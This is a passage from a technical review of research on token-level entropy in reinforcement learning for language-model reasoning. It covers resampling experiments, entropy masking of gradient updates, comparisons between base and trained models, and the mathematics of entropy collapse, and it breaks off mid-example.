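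A new continuation often begins with a sentence that means the same as the one it replaces, which makes it hard to tell whether the original sentence mattered. Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept only continuations whose first sentence differed enough in meaning from the original, as measured by a separate text-comparison model. They defined a sentence's importance as the difference between the final answers in these continuations and in those that kept the original sentence.

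Sentences that set out a plan, or that express doubt and backtrack, mattered more than sentences that recall a fact or carry out a calculation. Bogdan and colleagues got the opposite ranking from a cruder test, in which they interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer at once. In that test, calculations shifted the answer most. The two results are compatible because a calculation can be necessary even when the decision that led to it came earlier. In the divisibility problem, a model can't reach 40 without adding 33 and 19, but once it has decided to combine the two counts, it will perform that addition in almost every continuation.

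This fits the word lists of Wang and colleagues fairly well, since a sentence that turns back often starts with "Wait". But the word "Wait" may not itself be the decision, because the model may have been about to reconsider anyway and could have opened the same sentence with "Hmm" or "But". The sample is also small and consists of problems chosen because the model's answers to them vary.

### Do entropy and resampling agree?

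*Reasoning with Sampling* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026) compared how much final answers vary after large and small rises in entropy from one token to the next. It used the rise instead of the level because entropy often stays high for several tokens after a decision while the model works out the consequences. For each problem in MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the researchers picked five positions from the tenth of positions with the largest rises and five from the tenth with the smallest, and drew 16 continuations from each. The number of different final answers divided by the number of continuations was 0.63 after the large rises and 0.47 after the small ones.

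Entropy is therefore informative, but the contrast is modest. Even at the positions with the smallest rises, 16 continuations produced seven or eight different answers on average, because all the later choices were still open. The measure also counts different answers whether or not they are correct.

Zhou and colleagues use entropy in a method that improves an answer without any training. The method repeatedly cuts the current answer at one point, rewrites the rest, and keeps or rejects the new version by a rule that favours text to which the model assigns high probability. Cutting where entropy rises sharply instead of at random positions raised accuracy on MATH500 from 67.4 to 71.9 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 79.5 to 80.2 percent for Qwen3-8B-Base.

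In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the chance of a correct answer, which is what matters most for reinforcement learning. They took 1,610 answers to mathematics problems from seven small models and drew 64 continuations after every token, which took about 4,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor. A cliff token is one after which the estimated chance of success falls by more than a threshold, which varied between 0.18 and 0.24. They found 709 cliff tokens in 358 of the answers.

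Depending on the model, between 9 and 48 percent of these cliffs were at tokens to which the model had given a probability above 99 percent. Such large drops can't be real at these tokens. The chance of success before a token is the average of the chances after each possible token, weighted by their probabilities. If one token has 99 percent of the weight, the chance after it can differ from the chance before it by at most 0.01. Li proved this limit for improvements, and it holds for drops too. The results for Qwen3-8B therefore don't show that entropy misses almost half of the points where the model goes wrong.

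The near-certain cliffs are therefore most likely sampling errors. When the true chance of success is 50 percent, two independent sets of 64 continuations differ enough to register as a cliff at about one in 300 positions, and a single answer can have thousands of positions. A further test by Ko and colleagues is consistent with this. They took failed MATH500 answers and generated fresh continuations from just after the first cliff token and from just before it. For Llama-3.2-3B, which had few near-certain cliffs, restarting before the token raised success from 15 to 47 percent. For Qwen3-8B, where nearly half the cliffs were near-certain, it raised success only from 34 to 45 percent, based on nine answers.

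Another of the study's results is harder to attribute to noise. Between 18 and 62 percent of cliffs occurred where the model was uncertain and sampled a token other than the most likely one. Such tokens make up only 3 to 5 percent of all text. False alarms would be no more common at these tokens than at others, so the excess suggests a real link between uncertain positions and failure. But the study counts only drops, so it would miss an unlikely token that saved a failing answer.

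The same averaging argument implies that a position with almost no entropy can't account for much of the difference between rollouts, since nearly all of them have the same token there. A choice therefore needs high entropy to explain much of why some rollouts succeed and others fail, but high entropy doesn't guarantee that it will. A choice that explains little of that difference can still be valuable. In the example of ten choices, the lost branch had a probability of only 1 percent but was needed for every correct answer.

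*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests that most high-entropy tokens are not strategic choices. It identifies planning tokens by their function in the text. Most of them were among the 30 percent of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10 percent of those high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Entropy could still help locate planning tokens if they are rare. For example, if they made up 2 percent of a text and 60 percent of them had high entropy, they would make up 4 percent of the high-entropy tokens, twice their share of the whole text. The other 96 percent of high-entropy tokens would not be planning tokens. Even a planning token may not mark a decision, since a model may state a plan that it would have followed anyway.

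### What the entropy consists of

At the start of a sentence, a model may be unsure whether to write a connective, which connective to write, and what to say next. Its entropy there mixes all of these. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, separate them. They fix a list of 71 connectives plus formatting tokens, which they call scaffolding, and treat every other token as content. If scaffolding has total probability $s$ at a position, the entropy is exactly

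$$H = H_b(s) + s\,H^{S} + (1-s)\,H^{C}$$

where $H_b(s) = -s\log s-(1-s)\log(1-s)$ is the uncertainty about whether scaffolding comes next, $H^{S}$ is the entropy among the scaffolding tokens, and $H^{C}$ is the entropy among the content tokens.

Suppose that at one position the model has a 50% chance of writing a connective, with ten equally likely options, and that the next content word is certain either way. The entropy is 0.69 + 0.5 × 2.30 + 0 = 1.84 nats. At another position, no connective is possible and the model is equally likely to write 12 or 6, so the entropy is 0.69 nats. Ranking by entropy puts the first position well above the second, although only the second involves uncertainty about content.

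In real models this mixing was substantial and grew with training on mathematics. Papamichalis and Ruane computed what share of the highest-entropy fifth of positions were there mainly because of scaffolding. It was 0 to 3 percent in older models such as GPT-2, 19 to 24 percent in general-purpose Qwen models, and 26 to 41 percent in models trained further on mathematics or on the answers of a stronger reasoning model. When Qwen models read reference solutions to arithmetic problems, the top fifth by total entropy and the top fifth by content entropy had only 52 to 60 percent of their positions in common.

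Connectives may be where the strategy changes, in which case excluding them from the count excludes the decisions too. Papamichalis and Ruane measured how much the connective reveals about the first content token after it. In a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, it revealed 0.81 nats, more than a fair coin flip does, so the choice of connective clearly matters. But some of that information is ordinary grammar, since "because" and "however" lead to different next words even in texts that reach the same conclusion. The measurement also covers only the first content token, which comes well before the final answer. All the models in the audit had 3 billion parameters or fewer.

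### Does a model need its high-entropy tokens?

Another line of work deletes parts of the reasoning to test whether the high-entropy text carries it. If it does, a model should be able to answer from that text alone. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this with six models on mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions. It kept a fraction of the sentences, chosen by high entropy, by low entropy or at random, and had the model answer immediately. Earlier studies had mostly left out the random control.

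Selecting sentences for high or low entropy did not reliably beat random selection. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b answered AIME problems from half or less of its reasoning, it kept 78 to 90 percent of its original accuracy with random selection, 60 to 89 percent with the high-entropy sentences, and 40 to 79 percent with the low-entropy ones. All six models scored lower with high-entropy sentences than with random selection on both the AIME problems and the logic puzzles, though the gap on the puzzles was sometimes negligible.

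Keeping single tokens with low entropy did seem to help in mathematics, but because those tokens included numbers. Digits in a calculation tend to have low entropy, and a model can't finish the calculation without them. The experimenters confirmed this by restoring the model's original internal activations at the tokens they kept, so that broken grammar no longer mattered. Numbers alone then did better than low-entropy tokens in general, and low-entropy tokens without the numbers did worse than a random selection. On science questions, where numbers matter less, all the selections performed about the same.

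Papamichalis and Ruane found a similar result and a flaw in this kind of test. When a small reasoning model answered school arithmetic problems from half the tokens of its own reasoning, it scored 20 percent with the highest-entropy tokens, 39 percent with randomly scattered ones, and 62 percent with a random unbroken block. But the reasoning often stated the final answer before its end, so the model could copy it. When the model was given its full reasoning, deleting those statements cut accuracy from 75.5 to 41.2 percent. With the statements deleted, no method that selected tokens by their individual scores beat a random unbroken block in any setting they tried.

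These results are evidence against using entropy to measure which text a model needs in order to answer. They are much weaker evidence against the idea that decisions happen at high-entropy positions, because a choice can matter when the model makes it even if the resulting word isn't needed later. For example, if "however" leads a model to recheck a sum, the model can then rely on the corrected number, and deleting "however" at that point does no harm. Wang and colleagues tested the separate question of whether learning depends on such positions by training on the high-entropy tokens alone.

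### Rare tokens are something else again

The surprise of a token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, and the entropy of a position is the expected surprise of the next token. If two possible tokens have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the rare one has a surprise of 4.6 nats, but the entropy of the position is only 0.056 nats. A search for high entropy misses that position, while a search for low-probability tokens finds it whenever the model samples the rare token. But in the long-tailed distribution, the second search would also pick up the 12 percent of draws that are tokens with a probability of about 1 in 8,000 each, and most of those would probably be junk.

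Huang and colleagues found that the 1 percent of tokens with the lowest probability often included "But", "Wait", "Perhaps" and "Alternatively", while the 1 percent with the highest entropy were mostly "sqrt", "times" and line breaks. They take this as a reason to protect low-probability tokens rather than entropy in general, and they base their training method, Lp-Reg, on this idea.

Their list seems to contradict that of Wang and colleagues, where "wait" is a typical high-entropy word, but the two groups counted differently, which may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues averaged the entropy over every occurrence of a frequent word, while Huang and colleagues took the most extreme individual tokens. A word can have high entropy on average without dominating the top 1 percent. A list of words also shows only which tokens look exploratory, and a word like "wait" may introduce a useful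 correction or a pointless detour.

Resampling could show which rare tokens are useful, but the experiments so far have mostly missed them. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues left out every alternative with a probability below 5 percent. Ko and colleagues looked for cliffs only among the tokens that occurred in one answer per problem, and tried the ten most likely tokens only at positions where they had already found a cliff. A wider search would take a lot of compute, because testing ten rare alternatives at each position of a 4,000-token answer, with 30 continuations for each, requires 1.2 million continuations.

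## Does most of the learning happen at high-entropy tokens?

Wang and colleagues argue that most of the learning happens at high-entropy tokens. They make three claims that need separate evidence: training changes the model's choices at only a few positions, those positions have high entropy, and the model learns better when training updates it only there. The evidence that the changes are concentrated at a few positions is strong, but entropy only roughly predicts where they occur. The evidence that training only on high-entropy tokens works better comes mostly from two larger models, with no comparison to training on randomly chosen tokens.

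### Training on a fifth of the tokens

In the experiment of Wang and colleagues, the model writes complete answers and the checker scores them as usual, but only tokens at high-entropy positions contribute to the update. The objective is DAPO's with one extra factor:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i |o_i|}\sum_i\sum_t \mathbb{1}[H_{i,t} \ge \tau]\; \min\big(r_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\; \text{clip}(r_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat{A}_i\big)\right]$$

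For each batch, the algorithm sets the threshold $\tau$ so that 20 percent of the tokens have entropy at or above it. The factor $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for these tokens and 0 for the others, which removes the others from the gradient. The probabilities of the removed tokens can still change, because all positions share the same parameters.

This mask also drops some tokens that the model is unsure about. Wang and colleagues measured a threshold of 0.672 nats on Qwen3-8B. At that threshold, a model evenly split between subtracting 12 and subtracting 6 in the divisibility problem would get direct feedback on that choice, but a model that subtracts 12 only 10 percent of the time would not, because its entropy there is 0.33 nats.

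Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models with and without the mask on DAPO-Math-17K, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. They made 16 updates per batch and used neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus. They tested each model on six other sets of mathematics problems, sampling 16 answers per problem.

| Base model | Average score, all tokens | Average score, top 20% | Average answer length, all tokens | Average answer length, top 20% |
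|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 66.59 | 70.69 | 5,849 | 7,227 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.40 | 64.39 | 4,752 | 7,628 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.71 | 54.23 | 4,022 | 5,508 |

The advantage grows with model size, but it comes largely from a few problems. About three quarters of the 32B model's 4.1-point gain comes from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, which have 30 problems each. Its score rose by 11.04 points on the 2025 set, or about three more problems solved, but by only 0.52 points on MATH500. The scores have no error bars. The masked models also wrote longer answers, which may help on hard problems, although the 8B model's answers grew by 37 percent with almost no gain in accuracy.

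The 8B model did about as well when trained on the 10, 20 or 50 percent of tokens with the highest entropy. The two larger models did slightly worse with 10 percent than with 20, and clearly worse with all tokens. When the 8B model was trained on only the 80 percent of tokens with the lowest entropy, its performance dropped substantially. Wang and colleagues conclude that high-entropy tokens produce nearly all of the gain, and suggest that they do so by helping exploration. Policy entropy was highest with the 20 percent share from early in training until performance began to level off.

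The mask also helped the 32B model on programming problems, although its training data were mostly mathematical. The evidence from outside the Qwen family is weak. Llama-3.1-8B solved only about 1 percent of the training problems and often repeated words, so Wang and colleagues first trained it to imitate 10,000 correct answers from Qwen3-32B. The mask then gave a higher AIME score than training on all tokens, but they call this result less convincing because both scores were so low.

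They also tested whether training moves a model's uncertainty to different positions. They had the trained 14B model answer the test questions, then computed the entropy at each position of those answers under both the trained model and its base model. The highest-entropy fifth of positions overlapped by 86.67 percent between the two models, compared with the 20 percent expected from unrelated rankings. Training therefore mostly preserves the base model's pattern of uncertainty.

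This overlap does not show where the model's choices changed. If the model's probability of subtracting 12 rises from 10 percent to 90 percent, its decision has reversed, but its entropy at that position is 0.33 nats both before and after.

### What a random fifth of the tokens can do

Even if training on the highest-entropy fifth of tokens works as well as training on all of them, this shows something about high-entropy tokens in particular only if training on a random fifth works worse. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for Qwen3-8B-Base, using DAPO and a different set of training problems. The table gives the scores and their variation across repeated runs.

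| Tokens used in the update | AIME | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.83 ± 0.89 | 34.24 ± 1.07 | 25.69 ± 1.41 | 71.80 ± 1.31 | 34.39 ± 0.47 |
| Random 20% | 8.12 ± 0.96 | 32.83 ± 1.33 | 22.94 ± 1.52 | 70.91 ± 1.13 | 33.70 ± 0.71 |
| Highest-entropy 20% | 1.84 ± 1.34 | 33.67 ± 0.46 | 27.47 ± 1.52 | 74.41 ± 0.98 | 34.35 ± 1.14 |

The three averages are too close to separate given the variation between runs, but the scores on individual tests differ more. The high-entropy tokens gave the best result on MATH and by far the worst on AIME, where Wang and colleagues found their largest gains. This shows that the advantage is not general, but it doesn't refute the result for the 32B model, because the two studies used different training data and answer lengths, and the AIME scores here are all low.

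A random subset works because it estimates the full gradient without bias. Suppose a program keeps each token with probability 0.2 and multiplies the gradients of the tokens it keeps by five. A token with gradient $g$ then contributes $5g$ a fifth of the time and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is

$$0.2 \times 5g + 0.8 \times 0 = g$$

The same holds for every token, so the average update equals the update from all tokens. *Not All Tokens Are Needed* (Sang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any method that keeps each token with a known probability above zero and divides its gradient by that probability. Li, Wu and colleagues instead average over the tokens they keep, which gives nearly the same result when there are many tokens.

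The drawback is more noise, because the average squared size of the token's contribution is now $0.2 \times 25g^2 = 5g^2$, five times what it was. But each update averages over many thousands of tokens, which seems to remove most of the extra noise.

Sang and colleagues tested training on a random half of the tokens over five runs. Qwen3-8B solved 76.8 percent of MATH500 whether it trained on all tokens or a random half. On the 2024 AIME, it scored 25.7 percent with all tokens and 24.5 percent with a random half, a difference within the error bars. Always using the first half of each answer cut the MATH500 score to 63.3 percent. This selection is biased because tokens in the second half never contribute. Random halves were less dependable with an older 7-billion-parameter model, whose 2024 AIME score fell from 25.9 to 19.0 percent, though the error bars overlapped.

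Selecting by entropy is biased in the same sense. A token below the threshold is never selected, so reweighting can't restore its contribution. The bias could help or hurt, depending on whether the missing gradients are useful.

Training on a random fifth of the tokens would work even if the high-entropy tokens carried all of the useful signal, because the sample includes about a fifth of them. Its success therefore doesn't show that all tokens matter equally. Testing whether the signal is concentrated in high-entropy tokens requires training without them. When Li, Wu and colleagues trained on the 20 percent of tokens with the lowest entropy, scores stayed near zero on most measures and the answers shrank to almost nothing. This is good evidence that these tokens can't support learning by themselves.

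Leaving out only the highest-entropy fifth of tokens does less damage than Wang and colleagues' result suggests. *GMTS* (Lv, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on the other 80 percent. Its average score rose from 13.03 to 35.81, compared with 41.06 when training on all tokens. The model therefore achieved 81 percent of the full gain without any direct update from the tokens that Wang and colleagues' result credits with nearly all of it. Some of the gain may come from learning to present answers in the expected format, which wouldn't require better decisions. The remaining tokens also include many moderately uncertain choices, such as an 80–20 split between two options (0.50 nats of entropy).

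### Why high-entropy tokens have larger gradients

High-entropy tokens would dominate the update even if they were no more useful than other tokens. When the model samples a token with probability $p$, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the scores before the softmax has the length

$$G = \sqrt{(1-p)^2 + \sum_{j \ne i} p_j^2}$$

where $i$ is the sampled token and $p_j$ are the probabilities of the others. For an even choice between two tokens, $G$ is 0.71. If one token has probability 0.99 and the model samples it, $G$ is 0.014, fifty times smaller.

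Lv and colleagues prove that as the probability of the sampled token approaches one, the ratio of $\log G$ to the logarithm of the entropy also approaches one, so the length of the gradient and the entropy shrink together on a logarithmic scale. Measurements on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters showed a similar relation for the gradient with respect to those parameters, at least among tokens from the same answer.

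As a simplified example, suppose a fifth of positions are even choices between two tokens and the rest are split 99 to 1. The average squared gradients are 0.5 and 0.02, as before, so the even choices contribute 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 to the total and the other positions contribute 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016. Masking the other positions removes 80 percent of the tokens but only 14 percent of the expected squared gradient, so it's not surprising that training can give similar results with and without the mask.

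But a large gradient isn't necessarily useful. An even choice between the synonyms "so" and "thus" produces just as large a gradient as an even choice between 12 and 6.

Lv and colleagues' result also applies only when the model samples the likely token. If it samples the alternative, which has probability 0.01, $G$ is 1.40, a hundred times larger than for the likely token and twice as large as at an even choice. The position's entropy is 0.056 nats in both cases, so an entropy mask would discard one of the largest gradients in the answer. If that token started the only correct solution, its gradient would also be one of the most useful.

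Entropy is an even poorer guide to gradient size across different answers, because the advantage multiplies every gradient. In a group of eight with one success, the success has an advantage of +2.65 and each failure −0.38. A position with 0.1 nats in the successful answer then has about as much weight as one with 0.7 nats in a failure. Lv and colleagues' method, GMTS, accounts for this by ranking tokens by

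$$\delta_{i,t} = \big|H_{i,t}\, \omega_{i,t}\big|$$

where $\omega_{i,t}$ combines the advantage, the importance ratio and any KL penalty, and removes the reward signal from tokens that clipping has blocked. In their runs, training on the top 20 percent by this score beat the top 20 percent by entropy alone in all twelve comparisons on mathematics, programming and common-sense questions.

### Does the mask improve training?

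Those twelve comparisons also test the original mask on smaller models. Lv and colleagues trained models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters with both GRPO and DAPO. Entropy selection did better than training on all tokens in six cases and worse in six. The changes ranged from a gain of 1.1 points to a loss of 3.0 with GRPO on the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model (from an average of 49.45 to 46.43). Each result comes from a single random seed, so most of the small differences could be noise, but together the results show no consistent benefit.

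Wang and colleagues could answer that the benefit appears only in larger models, since their own 8B model gained just half a point. Their evidence would then be limited to the 14B and 32B results.

A random mask would be an especially informative control for the larger models. If training on a random fifth of the tokens also beat training on all of them, something other than entropy would have to explain the gain, such as a change in the size or noise of the updates. Without that control, the results for the larger models show that the entropy mask can help under one training recipe, but not that it helps by selecting decision points.

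### Swapping tokens between the base and trained models

The masking experiments control which tokens produce the update. The trained model may choose differently from the base model at other tokens too, because an update at one position changes probabilities at others. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, studied where the choices change by comparing a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with two models that other researchers had trained from it by reinforcement learning. One, called SimpleRL, was trained with GRPO, and the other with DAPO.

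At each position, Meng and colleagues gave both models the same text and measured how much their predictions differed. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares each model's probabilities with the average $M$ of the two:

$$D_{\text{JS}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v \pi_{\text{base}}(v)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(v)}{M(v)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v \pi_{\text{RL}}(v)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(v)}{M(v)}$$

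The sums run over all possible next tokens $v$. The divergence is 0 if the models agree exactly and $\log 2$, or 0.693, if they have no possible token in common. If the chance of subtracting 12 is 10 percent before training and 90 percent after, the divergence is 0.37. On AIME problems, the divergence was close to zero at more than 83 percent of positions for the DAPO model and more than 98 percent for SimpleRL. A model trained to imitate written answers had changed at many more positions.

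To test whether the few large differences matter, Meng and colleagues let the base model write an answer but drew the next token from the trained model wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. After a fixed number of these swaps, the base model continued alone. They also ran the reverse experiment, with the trained model writing and the base model supplying the swapped tokens. The table shows the results for the 2024 AIME, counting only swaps that changed the token.

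| Model writing the answer | Source of the swapped tokens | Swapped tokens per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

The experiment shows how few swaps are needed to restore the trained model's accuracy. Enough swaps were bound to restore it, because with a threshold of zero and no limit on swaps, the trained model would choose every token on which the two models differ, and the mixture would behave exactly like the trained model. The tiny differences at thousands of other positions did not add up to a large effect, though they could have.

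Accuracy rose gradually with the number of swaps, which suggests that the gain comes from dozens or hundreds of choices rather than one. Many of the new tokens looked interchangeable with the ones they replaced. Meng and colleagues take this to mean that a choice between near-synonyms can change the rest of the answer. If so, a token may be a decision point even when the alternatives seem equivalent. But the experiment replaced many tokens together, so it doesn't show that any particular synonym mattered.

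### Borrowing the trained model's first choice

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, reached a similar result with a simpler rule. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.00 to 19.32 percent. They then generated answers with the base model, substituting the trained model's most likely token only where the two models' most likely tokens differed. These substitutions changed about 4 percent of positions and raised accuracy to 18.44 percent, recovering 90.5 percent of the gain from training (95 percent confidence interval 77 to 109 percent). On MATH500, the same rule recovered between 87 and 107 percent of the gain for three pairs of models, including one from the Llama family.

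Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", as the trained model nearly always did, raised its accuracy to 13.23 percent and accounted for about a third of the gain. The later borrowed tokens added another 5.2 points, partly by changing what the base model wrote next. Its answers grew from about 3,200 to 6,200 tokens, nearly as long as the trained model's. Borrowing a small share of tokens can therefore change the text substantially.

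Zhang and colleagues also tested whether knowing where to intervene is enough. They kept the opening word and the same rule for finding disagreements, but at each disagreement they used the base model's most likely token instead of sampling. Accuracy was 14.74 percent, much closer to the result for the opening word alone than to 18.44 percent. Most of the gain after the opening word therefore came from the trained model's particular choices.

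Inserting words that merely look like reasoning lowered accuracy, to 4.48 percent when a rule forced "Wait" after certain formulas. In a sample of 38 successful answers, about three quarters of the tokens borrowed from the trained model were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2 percent were words such as "Wait" and "Alright". The connectives near the top of Wang and colleagues' list are thus a small part of what the trained model contributed, at least by number.

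### Does entropy show where the changes are?

Both swapping methods select positions by disagreement between models rather than by entropy, so they need a trained model to compare with. Entropy would be more convenient because it can be measured before training, but how well it predicts the changes from training depends on how the model was trained.

With SimpleRL, the large changes were mostly at positions where the base model had high entropy. With DAPO, they occurred across a wide range of entropy, including at many positions where the base model had been confident. Meng and colleagues also compared two DAPO versions of a 7-billion-parameter model and found that raising the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 increased the share of changes at low-entropy positions. The evidence that changes concentrate at high-entropy positions is therefore weakest for DAPO with the higher limit, which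 Wang and colleagues used in the 80/20 experiment.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book of small-budget experiments, reports a stronger link. Verma took 2,048 tokens of mathematical text that Qwen3-14B had written by always choosing its most likely token, and measured how much training changed each token's log-probability. The size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the base model's entropy, and the 10 percent of tokens with the highest entropy accounted for 70.3 percent of the total change. Verma concludes that reinforcement learning changes almost only "fork tokens".

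Much of that correlation would arise even if training affected every position equally. Suppose training raised the score of the most likely token by 0.5 everywhere. A token with probability 0.5 would rise to 0.62, an increase of 0.22 in log-probability. A token with probability 0.999 has almost no room to rise, so it would reach only 0.9994, an increase of 0.0004 in log-probability. The first increase is more than 500 times the second. The sample also contains only the base model's most likely tokens from the first 64 positions of each answer, so we can't use it to tell what happened to unlikely alternatives.

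The same effect makes large divergences more easily reached at uncertain positions. Where the model was nearly certain, its scores have to move much further to change its preference. The changes DAPO made at low-entropy positions are therefore harder to dismiss as side effects of small shifts in the scores.

Knowing exactly where a model is changing may not improve training much. Meng and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model with extra weight on the tokens whose probabilities had moved most since the rollouts, and another with extra weight on those that had moved least. Over three runs, they averaged 45.05 and 44.92 percent respectively, compared with 42.48 for ordinary DAPO. Favouring the tokens that had moved least should have hurt performance if only the changing positions mattered.

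The trained models mostly chose tokens that were already likely under the base model. At positions where the two models diverged strongly, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 80 percent of the time with DAPO and more than 90 percent with SimpleRL. The top token had a base probability below 1 percent at only about 5 percent of these positions with DAPO, and at almost none with SimpleRL. Meng and colleagues suggest that these rare cases may still contribute to DAPO's better results, but they did not test their effect separately.

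## Why does training eliminate rare but useful choices?

The trained models that Meng and colleagues examined almost never favoured a token that the base model had given a probability below 1 percent. One reason is that a model learns only from the tokens it samples. A token with probability 0.90 is sampled 45 times as often as one with probability 0.02, and a few early failures can make the rare token even rarer before its successes have much effect.

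Policy entropy falls as training shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones. Researchers call it *entropy collapse* when this happens fast and leaves rollouts nearly alike. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and saw its policy entropy drop from about 0.25 nats to nearly zero, mostly within the first 50 steps. The curve looked much the same with eight updates per batch as with one, so reusing old rollouts can't be the main cause.

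Entropy collapse also slows learning. When rollouts are nearly identical, more groups earn the same reward throughout and so give no learning signal, and tokens with probability near 1 contribute almost no gradient. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites a theoretical result that policy entropy limits the size of the policy gradient when training does nothing to maintain entropy.

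### When entropy falls and when it rises

The effect of one small update on entropy follows from the softmax. Suppose the update changes the score of each token $a$ at some position by a small amount $\Delta z_a$. The token's probability then changes by about

$$\Delta p_a \approx p_a\Big(\Delta z_a - \sum_b p_b\,\Delta z_b\Big)$$

so a token gains probability only if its score rises by more than the average. Putting this into the definition of entropy gives

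$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_a p_a \log p_a\Big(\Delta z_a - \sum_b p_b\,\Delta z_b\Big) = -\,\text{Cov}_{a\sim p}\big(\log p_a,\; \Delta z_a\big)$$

Entropy therefore falls when the scores of already likely tokens rise the most.

The policy gradient determines how the scores change. Let $A_a$ be the expected advantage of token $a$, meaning how far the average reward after that token exceeds the average reward at that position. Averaged over all possible rollouts, a step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the token's score by $\eta\,p_a A_a$. The factor $p_a$ appears because the token has to be sampled before it can earn anything. Substituting this gives the result that Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*:

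$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}_{a\sim p}\big(\log p_a,\; p_a A_a\big)$$

Entropy falls when the likely tokens tend to be the better ones, and rises when the unlikely tokens tend to be better. A competent base model is usually right to prefer its likely tokens, so we should expect entropy to fall. Cui and colleagues checked this on Qwen2.5-7B, treating each complete answer as a single action. The covariance between how likely an answer was and how good it was stayed positive throughout training, and its curve had much the same shape as that of the decline in entropy. The covariance was larger on easy problems, where the model's likelier answers are more reliably correct.

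The proof assumes that every token in every context has its own adjustable score, so the formula leaves out changes that spread between positions through shared parameters.

### One update on three tokens

The formula describes an average over all rollouts, but each update depends on the few that the model happens to sample. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, which gives an entropy of 0.38 nats. The model samples the third token and the rollout fails, with an advantage of −1. With a step size of 1, the sampled token's score changes by −(1 − 0.02) = −0.98, and the other two rise by 0.90 and 0.08. The softmax then gives probabilities of 0.959, 0.038 and 0.003. If the same rollout had succeeded, with an advantage of +1, they would be 0.742, 0.150 and 0.108.

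The table adds the two cases in which the model samples the likely token. The names come from *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

| Sampled token | Result | New probabilities | New entropy | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Success | 0.914, 0.068, 0.018 | 0.34 | Exploitation |
| 0.90 | Failure | 0.884, 0.094, 0.022 | 0.42 | Error-correction |
| 0.02 | Success | 0.742, 0.150, 0.108 | 0.75 | Exploration |
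| 0.02 | Failure | 0.959, 0.038, 0.003 | 0.18 | Suppression |

After the update from a single failure, the model would sample the rare token about once in 300 visits to this position, down from about once in 50. The same update cuts the middle token's probability by more than half, even though the model didn't sample that token, because the lost probability goes mostly to the token that was already likely.

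A step size of 1 is far larger than those used in real training, where clipping also limits the change. With the usual clipping limit of 0.2, one batch can reduce a token's probability by roughly 20 percent, so going from 0.020 to 0.003 would take about eight batches.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, work out where the boundary between likely and unlikely tokens lies. If an update raises the score of one token and leaves the others alone, entropy rises when that token's probability is below $e^{-H}$ and falls when it is above. In the example, the boundary is $e^{-0.38}$, or 0.69. A GRPO update moves every score at the position, which shifts the boundary. With $S_a = p_a(H + \log p_a)$, the change in entropy from sampling token $k$ is

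$$\Delta H \approx -\alpha\Big(S_k - \sum_a p_a S_a\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate times the importance ratio and the advantage.

The correction can reverse the prediction. Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, and 1,000 others share the remaining 0.2. The simple boundary is 0.09, so rewarding the 0.3 token, which is above it, should lower entropy. Under the corrected formula, entropy rises instead, because the update also lowers the probability of the 0.5 token, bringing the two probabilities closer together.

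Entropy falls because likely tokens lead to rewards more often than unlikely ones. If rewards were independent of the token chosen, entropy would not tend to fall, at least to first order, because the term in brackets averages to zero over tokens sampled from the current model.

### How a better branch can die

Suppose the model takes its usual branch 98 percent of the time at some position and a rare one 2 percent of the time. The usual branch leads to a correct answer in 20 percent of rollouts and the rare one in 30 percent. The average success rate is 20.2 percent, so the rare branch has a positive expected advantage, and the average update should make it more likely.

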